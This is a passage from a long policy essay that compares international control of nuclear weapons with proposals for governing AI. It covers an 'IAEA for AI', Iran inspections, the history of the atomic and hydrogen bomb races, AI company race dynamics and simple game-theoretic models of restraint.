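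She is also sceptical of the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most nuclear crises have been quarrels about where that line lies, and governments drew it by negotiation. Röhrlich is warning against treating the past as a blueprint, but her point also weakens some other critics' arguments. Governments founded the IAEA while they disagreed about a great deal. Stewart's condition seems truer of strong obligations than of the agency itself, since the treaty that made safeguards general came thirteen years later, after France and China had also tested bombs.

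### What members would get

In return for accepting nuclear safeguards, most states get the IAEA's help in using nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power generation, and some confidence that their neighbours are not building bombs. An IAEA for AI would need to offer something equivalent, and the IAEA itself had trouble with this part of the bargain from the start.

The IAEA was supposed to distribute nuclear material. But according to the official history that Marginal Revolution quotes, the United States, its main sponsor, preferred to supply other countries directly so that the administration and Congress could choose the recipients. In 1958 the United States also accepted inspections by Euratom, the European atomic energy community, in place of the IAEA's. According to the same history, the agency "remained essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years.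 The United States could easily bypass an AI agency in the same way, by selling chips and access to models to friendly countries on its own terms.

An agency with chips to distribute might still find that few governments want them. Horowitz and Kahn point to models that anyone can download. If these are good enough for most businesses, and for most military work such as intelligence and logistics, governments have less reason to want controlled chips or to accept inspectors in exchange for them. They also argue that the value of AI increases by degrees, while even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. That would make an AI agreement harder to keep, because a member that held back would see non-members gain on it month by month. But it could also make joining easier to accept, because a member that stayed below the limit would keep almost all of AI's benefits.

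The best reply is that inspection could reassure rivals. Brundage argues that if auditors checked everyone with very large amounts of compute against the same minimum standards, no developer would have to abandon caution for fear that its rivals already had. He calls this breathing room. The leading countries and companies would benefit most, because they are the ones that fear each other. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, the leading powers exempted their own weapons and inspected everyone else. An AI agency that offered reassurance would need the United States and China to want inspection for themselves.

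### Iran, and what happens after a violation

The IAEA can inspect, assess the evidence and report to its members and the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement therefore depends on what the great powers want. Its main example is Iran, where whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s and inspectors confirmed violations. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which led to an agreement under which Iran reduced its programme and gave inspectors broad access. The agreement took effect in 2016, but it began to fall apart after the United States withdrew two years later and restored its sanctions.

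Wasil finds the same pattern in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can demand entry to a site at twelve hours' notice. Its members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block anything stronger. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, also have vetoes on the Council.

In June 2023 Afina and Lewis counted Iran among the IAEA's successes, but qualified this with "thus far". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to those sites since. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

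The agency's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms, on 13 June 2025, before the first bombs fell. Enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much there is, what form it is in or where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors have never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

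On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of what Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) calls "stonewalling". Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Nuclear controls failed in different ways in Iraq and Iran. In Iraq, inspectors missed the programme, but enforcement was then very effective because the country had just lost a war. In Iran, inspectors found a great deal, but governments could not agree for long on how to respond. When two of them used force, the inspectors lost their access. Bombing data centres to enforce an AI treaty, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested, would probably lead to a similar loss. A government under attack would stop reporting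 the location of its chips, which are easier to move than centrifuges.

Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, still favours an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be sufficient. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran. The dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot tell from its centrifuges. He expects inspections of AI to have similar limits. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth-largest, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research.

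The nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats would have a year to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks the equivalent interval for AI might be months, but could be hours or less for some important changes, and nobody yet knows. Inspectors' reports are of little use if a dangerous step is finished before the Security Council can act on them.

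Wasil still sees a use for verification. In his view governments should not expect an agreement to last for ever, only until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. This lowers the standard that enforcement has to meet, but training also needs less computation as methods improve. If the requirement fell only threefold a year for ten years, a run that takes 10^26 operations today could be done on a single H100 chip in about seven weeks. Improvement may well slow down long before then, especially under a treaty. If it did not, ten years would be too long for any agreement based on counting chips.

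### Reaching private companies

Governments owned most of the sensitive nuclear technology when the IAEA opened, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists this difference among Stewart's reasons for rejecting the IAEA model, and Röhrlich mentions it as a popular counterargument.

The weakest of the main objections is that private companies, rather than governments, develop AI. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, but private companies own many of the reactors its inspectors visit. Each government requires the operators on its territory to keep records and admit inspectors. The United States could pass a law requiring the same of OpenAI and Anthropic, and China could require it of its own developers.

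Some companies have also offered access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would see internal systems and data much as its own risk staff do, report incidents and check its published figures. Few governments give nuclear inspectors that much access. But a company can withdraw a voluntary offer, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how quickly contact with an outside evaluator can lead to conflict over confidential information. Krawec suggests borrowing another nuclear practice, the confidentiality of states' declarations to the IAEA, because developers might list their hardware more willingly if only the inspectors saw the list.

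Governments may be more reluctant than companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods they used to find the weaknesses in cryptography. An international inspector with real access to either company might learn those methods, and might come from a country whose intelligence service wants them. The IAEA has had to protect secrets too, but mostly those of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would start with the most sensitive sites of the most powerful states, and those states would have good reasons to limit what its staff could see.

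### Objections to a copy and objections to any agency

Some of these objections would disappear if the new agency were less like the IAEA, but others would apply to any international body able to restrain a great power.

| Objection | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| AI has no equivalent of uranium | A copy of the IAEA. It also applies to any limit on compute, once small clusters are enough |
| States do not agree on the danger | Any agency that can stop a project, but hardly at all an incident register |
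| Members gain too little | A copy, because the IAEA mostly rewards states that lack the technology |
| Nobody enforces the findings | Any agency that inspects the great powers |
| The technology changes too fast | A copy with fixed quantities, and to a lesser degree any agency |
| Private companies build AI | Neither, if their governments are willing |

The bodies that critics prefer also face the problem of enforcement. Afina and Lewis recommend the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. The United Nations has since created such a panel for AI. Horowitz and Kahn add the International Civil Aviation Organization. None of these can make a powerful state obey, and they work mainly because states have little to gain by defying them. Both pairs of critics also mention the US Food and Drug Administration, which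 can keep a product off the market, but it is a national regulator backed by one country's courts and police.

An incident register or a set of common standards could therefore start without settling most of these disputes, but it would do little to slow the race between developers. To slow it, an agency would need registered chips, limits that it could revise every year, tests inside the companies, and the consent of the United States and China. Registering chips and running the tests are partly engineering problems, and engineers are working on them, but consent is up to the two governments. Röhrlich found that the states that built the nuclear regime adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones available.

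## How a warning can feed a race

An agency able to slow AI would need the consent of the United States and China, but warnings about AI do not always make that consent more likely. An official who hears that a technology could decide which country dominates the world may conclude that rivals will build it, that no agreement will stop them in time, and that his own country must therefore build it first. This is race framing, which describes the development of a technology as a contest that one side must win.

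The scientists giving the warnings often supply the first two premises themselves. The atomic scientists stressed the bomb's power and the short life of the American monopoly, and AI scientists stress how capable AI may become and how competition makes its development hard to stop. Both groups meant these claims as reasons for an agreement. But officials trust their own judgement about whether an agreement is politically possible, and an official who thinks it is impossible is left with two good reasons to hurry. Even the Franck Report included advice on how to lengthen the American lead if control failed.

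### The letter of 1939

The American bomb began with a warning about a rival. In the summer of 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist in America, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon. He thought it conceivable, though much less certain, that this would lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". One of them, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

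In his letter, Einstein asked for a go-between with the government, a supply of uranium ore and money to speed up the experiments. He said nothing about controlling the weapon. His only evidence about Germany, given in the last paragraph, was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

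Roosevelt saw the letter in October and appointed a committee, which began with a grant of 6,000 dollars. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, did more to make the project urgent later. In the spring of 1940 they worked out that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from it and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return, so Britain should start at once even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Their work reached Washington through a British report, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved a large programme.

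### What Germany was doing

The fear of a German bomb had some basis. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and the German army took over uranium research when the war began. But *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. At the end of 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the army handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, became convinced that a bomb was not worth pursuing and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket cost about two billion marks, while the uranium research had a budget of perhaps ten million. The United States formally established the Manhattan Project that August, two months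 after Speer's decision.

Historians still disagree about how to describe the German effort. Mark Walker, the leading specialist, agrees that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort, but thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the German project worked out how a bomb would function. Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, wrote half a page on the subject in a 42-page report on reactors.

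The Allies raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not racing to build one. Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without the threat of a German bomb, there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

Some of this was visible at the time. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed the German journals for the first few years and found the results reassuring. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited. (Georgy Flerov had inferred the opposite about America when its physicists stopped publishing.) In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, though he warned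 that they might be feigning ignorance. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German literature systematically, but accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated it as proof.

Haydn Belfield, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, draws a lesson from this for people who worry about AI, which is that they should make sure they are in a race before they sprint. His other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate found four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield argues that in both cases, talented people who dreaded a weapon sped up its development by years because they believed an enemy was ahead.

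The obvious objection is that the choice made in 1939 was reasonable given what anyone knew then, and Belfield largely accepts this. If the scientists had stayed silent and Germany had built a bomb, Hitler would have had a monopoly. Recent research strengthens the objection. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by the middle of 1940. That was still possible when Einstein signed his letter, and Germany had not yet made a decision that a spy could report. Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009) records that Einstein later called signing the letter the "one great mistake in my life", but added that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification.

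So Belfield's lesson is hard to apply at the start of a project, when the rival may not yet know its own plans. It applies much better to 1943 and 1944, when there was evidence to find and the Allies had strong reason to look for it.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944, was the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience once Germany was out of the race. He doubted from the beginning that his work there was justified. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

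In March 1944, General Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that this shocked him, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Bohr also talked to him about an arms race between East and West. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project and asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He disproved most of it, but he had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving before he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

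Rotblat wrote this forty years later, and his memory of a dinner conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But Groves said much the same under oath in 1954, testifying that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

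By then the United States had the largest lead it would ever have, and it did not slow down. The project had cost too much to abandon, the war with Japan was not over, and the general in charge already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. This is a problem for the argument that a country should win the race first and be careful afterwards. A government with a safe lead must also recognize that it has one and be willing to give up some of it to be careful.

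### A race with a real rival

The argument over the hydrogen bomb began after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman apparently first heard of the weapon early in October. Some Los Alamos scientists feared that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had studied the idea since 1942, pressed for a rapid programme, as did Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 bill for civilian control. In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the new bomb to obliterate 100 square miles or more, compared with the roughly three square miles the Franck committee had expected from an atomic bomb.

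Oppenheimer's committee of advisers met on 29 and 30 October and answered the race argument. The majority of the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the United States never to build the weapon. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote separately, called the weapon "almost one of genocide" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). They proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge with it not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test.

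Supporters of the bomb thought the Soviet Union would eventually build it too, so giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the weapon might be critically useful against a large enemy force. He thought it unwise to renounce any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have.

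On 31 January 1950, Truman met for a few minutes with his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. He did not ask whether the Russians were building it or what would happen if they had it first. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he promised that work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". The Baruch Plan had already failed, and nobody expected such a plan soon. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

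This time the race was real, because Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear weapons since before the American decision. Andrei Sakharov, a leading one, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. The advisers' hope of leading by example would therefore probably have failed. Their argument that fission bombs would be enough for retaliation was stronger. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and in the same month it exploded a fission bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With such bombs, it could have come second for a year or two and still been able to retaliate. Urey, who also came to support the hydrogen bomb, equated coming second with the loss of American liberty.

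### Companies that race in order to be careful

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk, who was then warning loudly about AI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked what Musk thought of starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", and the idea led to OpenAI. In 2021 several of OpenAI's senior staff, worried about safety, left to found Anthropic, which describes its position as a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. Musk fell out with OpenAI and signed the pause letter of March 2023, two weeks after incorporating his own AI company.

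Each founder accepted that the technology was decisive and that others would build it, and added that his own team would be more careful. This argument has some merit, because a company with a frontier model can study the dangers of such models at first hand and show that safety measures are affordable. But every such company gives the others one more competitor to fear. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pictured the result in TIME in 2023 as a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that a sprint may break the ice, but bets that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also try.

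A company's safety promises are also harder to keep when its rivals make none. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and kept a narrower one, to consider delay if it believed both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan explained that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors were blazing ahead. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

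These changes may have made the documents more honest, since few people expected a company to stop alone for long. But they also make each company's caution depend on that of its least careful serious rival.

### From companies to governments

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Critics complained that its report gave little evidence of a similar Chinese programme, which Belfield would have checked for first. When the Department of Energy later made a similar appeal, Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected that the original project had continued after Germany dropped out of the race.

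In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed the commission's idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They accepted that superintelligence could be decisive, so they expected rivals to stop anyone who tried to get it alone. They argued that satellites and spies would discover a huge secret laboratory. China could sabotage it by cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it was already close to the actual situation.

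The proposal starts from two premises of the race argument but reaches a different conclusion, deterrence by sabotage. It would work only if each side could track the other's progress and both roughly agreed on what counted as going too far. A government that misjudged its rival's progress or the agreed limit could start a war over a data centre. The paper also recommended that the United States stay competitive in chips, so it did not call for an end to the race.

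### Does the race exist?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talking about an AI race could be dangerous, even before anyone is racing. They argued that such talk makes rivals suspicious and makes caution look like defeat. They distinguished this danger from the dangers of running a race and of somebody winning it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people who feared a machine that might seize control of the world so often proposed building another one sooner, when they had hardly considered getting everyone not to build it. In April 2026, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she argued that AI companies are plainly going fast, but this doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. She compared them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates because their enemies are doing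 the same, with no idea what is inside. The companies can use the race to excuse the risks or dismiss the idea of coordination, she argued, only if going fast does serve their interests.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. On this view, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese rivals. OpenAI kept its methods private when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models for training their own.

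The leaks weaken the premise that the technology is decisive, but they support the premise that rivals will build it, since a rival that sets up thousands of false accounts is competing.

American officials who speak of a race often say openly what they would give up to win it. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 makes "dominance in this global race" its main aim. Vice President Vance worried that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, held that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Democrats share much of this view. Senator Chuck Schumer said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson quote all of these statements in order to disagree with them.

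The officials have a better case than their slogans suggest. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal if it comes at the right point. When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026, the American government learned of them first and could start repairing its networks before an adversary had the method. If a country found such a flaw second, its adversary might have read its secrets in the meantime. Some people who fear superintelligence add that a large American lead would leave room to slow down at the dangerous point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so the lead a country hopes to use for safety may never appear. The events of 1944 also count against the idea, because the lead did appear then and the Americans used none of it for restraint.

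Arbel and Tokson admit one exception to their view that no lead will last. If AI systems improve themselves, the first country to reach that stage might pull away from the rest. They expected bottlenecks in chips and electricity to prevent this, but two months later the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies believed they were close to automating AI research. The exception now deserves more weight than Arbel and Tokson gave it.

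A warning about AI gives only limited support to the case for racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no country became supreme by developing electricity or the car first. AI would differ only if it improved itself suddenly, and then its makers would have no time to correct mistakes before a vastly more powerful version appeared. Coming second is therefore tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology, and hurrying is most dangerous if AI is the kind that rewards whoever gets there first. The post says little about the intermediate case the officials have in mind, in which AI brings a large military advantage and a modest risk of disaster.

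### An example with numbers

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a powerful AI system or hold back. If only one builds, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both build or both hold back, each gets 60. But if either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| What happens | A country's expected payoff | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
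| It builds alone | 100 × (1 − p) | 90 | 50 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both build | 60 × (1 − p) | 54 | 30 |
| Only its rival builds | 20 × (1 − p) | 18 | 10 |

At p = 0.1, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, building gives 90 instead of 60, and if the rival builds, it gives 54 instead of 18. So both build and get 54, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little without enforcement because each side gains by breaking it.

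When p rises above 0.4, 100 × (1 − p) falls below 60, and holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back. At p = 0.5, a country that broke an agreement would get 50 instead of 60. Building is still the best reply to a rival who builds, since it gives 30 and holding back gives 10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies it to superintelligence, calls it a trust dilemma. Both sides can settle on restraint or on racing, and either outcome is stable.

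The amount of trust needed for restraint depends on p. In this example, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 2(1 − p)/(3p). That threshold is two in three at p = 0.5 and one in six at p = 0.8. Inspectors would be useful even without the power to punish, because they could give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back.

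The threshold of 0.4 comes from the chosen payoffs, a gain of 40 from winning and a loss of 60 from catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the general rule that the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Making second place worse does not change the threshold, though it does raise the amount of trust a country needs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a similar model that also allows one country to be ahead, estimates the tail risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent. Under the rule, a risk that size makes an agreement stable only if catastrophe is nearly six times as bad as winning is good, a condition easily met for anyone who counts human extinction as the catastrophe.

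*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, and a higher risk of shared catastrophe does not deter the race. The table helps to explain why. A country that is sure its rival will build chooses between 60 × (1 − p) and 20 × (1 − p), and the first is three times the second however large p becomes. The risk cancels out because the country faces it either way. The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore differ mainly in whether a country can believe that its rival will wait.

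Fear of losing may also push people to take more risk than the payoffs justify. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated game in which two players who always develop safely can each expect a payoff of 59. Two who never do can each expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk a player can accumulate through unsafe choices, so safe play is better for the pair when p exceeds about 13 per cent. As its title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A false report of a missile gap could have the same effect on a government.

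### Danger to the builder

A warning about AI can change two numbers in this example. If the warning persuades a government that the technology is more powerful than the government had thought, the prize for building alone rises. If that prize doubles to 200, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and a risk of 0.5 no longer makes an agreement stable. If the warning persuades the government that the builder cannot control what he builds, the risk, p, rises and restraint becomes more attractive. A warning therefore speeds the race if it conveys the technology's power but not the danger to the builder.

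The government's rival also has to believe the second part. If one country puts p at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.1, the country at 0.1 will build regardless, and the other, knowing this, will build too. Both will also build if each thinks it would be more careful, and so puts the risk at 0.1 if it builds and 0.5 if its rival does. Each then expects building alone to be worth 90, and at least one of them is wrong. The founders of the safety-minded AI companies were in roughly this position.

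The atomic scientists could do little to raise p, because an atomic bomb threatened mainly the country it fell on. Their warning made a world where every country had bombs look worse, but it did not make a monopoly less attractive, or make it safer to have no bombs while an enemy had some. In game-theoretic terms, building bombs remained the best reply for the United States to anything the Soviet Union might do.

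The one exception was the fear, raised by Teller in 1942, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, which is unlike the usual logic of a race. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that the physicists stayed worried until the first test in July 1945 and held it anyway, and attributes the decision partly to fear of a German bomb. Germany had surrendered in May, so that fear can't explain why the test went ahead, though it can explain why the project existed. The better explanation is that calculation had convinced most of the physicists that the chance of ignition was practically zero.

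Nobody can do that calculation for AI, so the case for restraint rests on a disputed number, while anyone can see AI's power in what current models do. Many of the warnings also concern what other people might do with AI, such as attacking a power grid or designing a pathogen. Those dangers are real, but they resemble the bomb's, and a minister who hears mostly about them will want his own country to have the best models. Even the extinction statement ranked AI with nuclear war, a danger that governments have mostly met by arming themselves.

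## Where the comparison breaks down, and what an analogy can still show

AI differs from the bomb in many ways, including the danger that an AI system may pose to its own builder. A difference matters to this comparison only if it changes what scientists can achieve by warning people, and some of the best-known differences change that very little. But even if AI resembled the bomb in every respect, the campaign of 1945 to 1950 would be hard to learn from because it happened only once.

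### What one case can prove

People draw different lessons from the failure of international control. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) takes it as a sign that one powerful monopoly may be less feasible than partial measures against particular dangers. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Others blame Baruch. Each explanation fits the outcome, so the outcome alone cannot show which is right.

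The plan's failure is even weaker evidence about the scientists' tactics if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that it was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose that the scientists' lobbying gave a treaty a 2 per cent chance, and that the best possible lobbying would have given it 4 per cent. The chance of failure was then 98 per cent with their lobbying and would have been 96 per cent with the best, so the failure alone is almost no evidence of whether they lobbied well.

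Zaidi and Dafoe list the changes that might have made a difference. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world, perhaps if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. The two powers might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or been closer in military strength. Their leaders might have feared an arms race far more than they did. The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force. The scientists could hope to influence only one of these factors, American leaders' fear of an arms race.

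The thin Soviet record makes the problem worse. Historians can follow the argument in Washington almost week by week, but they must reconstruct Stalin's reasoning from scattered documents and late recollections such as Gromyko's. So they know least about the government whose consent the scientists most needed. Anyone asking today what the Chinese leadership would accept on AI has much the same difficulty, without the benefit of hindsight.

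The campaign's individual steps are more informative than its outcome, because a historian can often trace how one led to another. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into examining their own government's plans for international control. The two debates also became linked in Congress, where Republicans who sided with the army on the domestic law tended to side with it on the international plan too. The scientists' one great victory, civilian control, therefore weakened their campaign for international control, which would be worth knowing even if no campaign could have produced a treaty.

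### Six differences and the lessons they affect

The table covers the differences most directly relevant to a scientists' campaign. Whether inspectors could check software and chips is a separate problem that mainly affects how an agency would be designed.

| Difference | Lesson it weakens | Lesson it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI, whereas a government built the bomb | Deciding who runs the government's programme settles the domestic question | A national legislature is easier to persuade than a rival power |
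| More than a billion people use AI, and it earns money | An authority could take over the dangerous work and few people would miss it | A campaign needs allies who have their own reasons to join |
| AI's worst harms are hard to picture | A vivid description will make people grasp the danger | Frightened people need a remedy they believe in |
| AI has had no Hiroshima | A shock will make radical plans thinkable | Officials may lose interest before anyone has written a plan |
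| AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling | A race will in time give way to arms control | A government with a lead may not use it to slow down |
| AI scientists are campaigning while the work goes on | The makers can point to a finished weapon | Officials may treat a warning from inside as a security problem |

Ownership is the difference that most changes the domestic fight. In 1945 Congress was writing the law for a government monopoly, so the physicists could direct their whole domestic campaign at Congress. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, counted 51 notable machine learning models that companies built in 2023 and only two that governments built. The money is also private. The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded in 1945, compares the Manhattan Project's cost of less than $50 billion with more than $400 billion of investment in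 AI data centres in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Civilians already own AI, so a campaign for civilian control has no target. Companies can also lobby legislators with money and customers of a kind that the War Department did not have.

People also use AI every day, so an international takeover would disrupt more lives now than it would have in 1946. Almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project would have noticed if an international authority had taken over Oak Ridge that year. According to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), the American government kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use in the 1940s and loosened its control in the 1950s for fear of falling behind. An authority that took over frontier AI now would take away a service people pay for. It also could not easily leave the harmless part in private hands because, as Klyman and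 Piliero point out, a system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

AI's harms are hard to picture, but it is easy to overrate how much this matters. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the risk of AI accidents to seem subtle, dependent on theory or even fantastic. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the harm AI may do to a nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of damage that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. Such a danger is a poor subject for an article like Urey's. But half of Americans stayed unworried despite the photographs from Hiroshima, so a clearer picture of AI's dangers might not help much either.

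AI has had no Hiroshima, and this difference has more serious consequences. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda suggests that a single decisive event may never come and that AI might instead improve step by step and spread as electricity did. Panda adds that people can fail to recognize even a dramatic event. In 1949, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, analysts still argued over whether it came from a bomb or an accident. Truman seems to have continued to doubt that the Soviet Union had the weapon.

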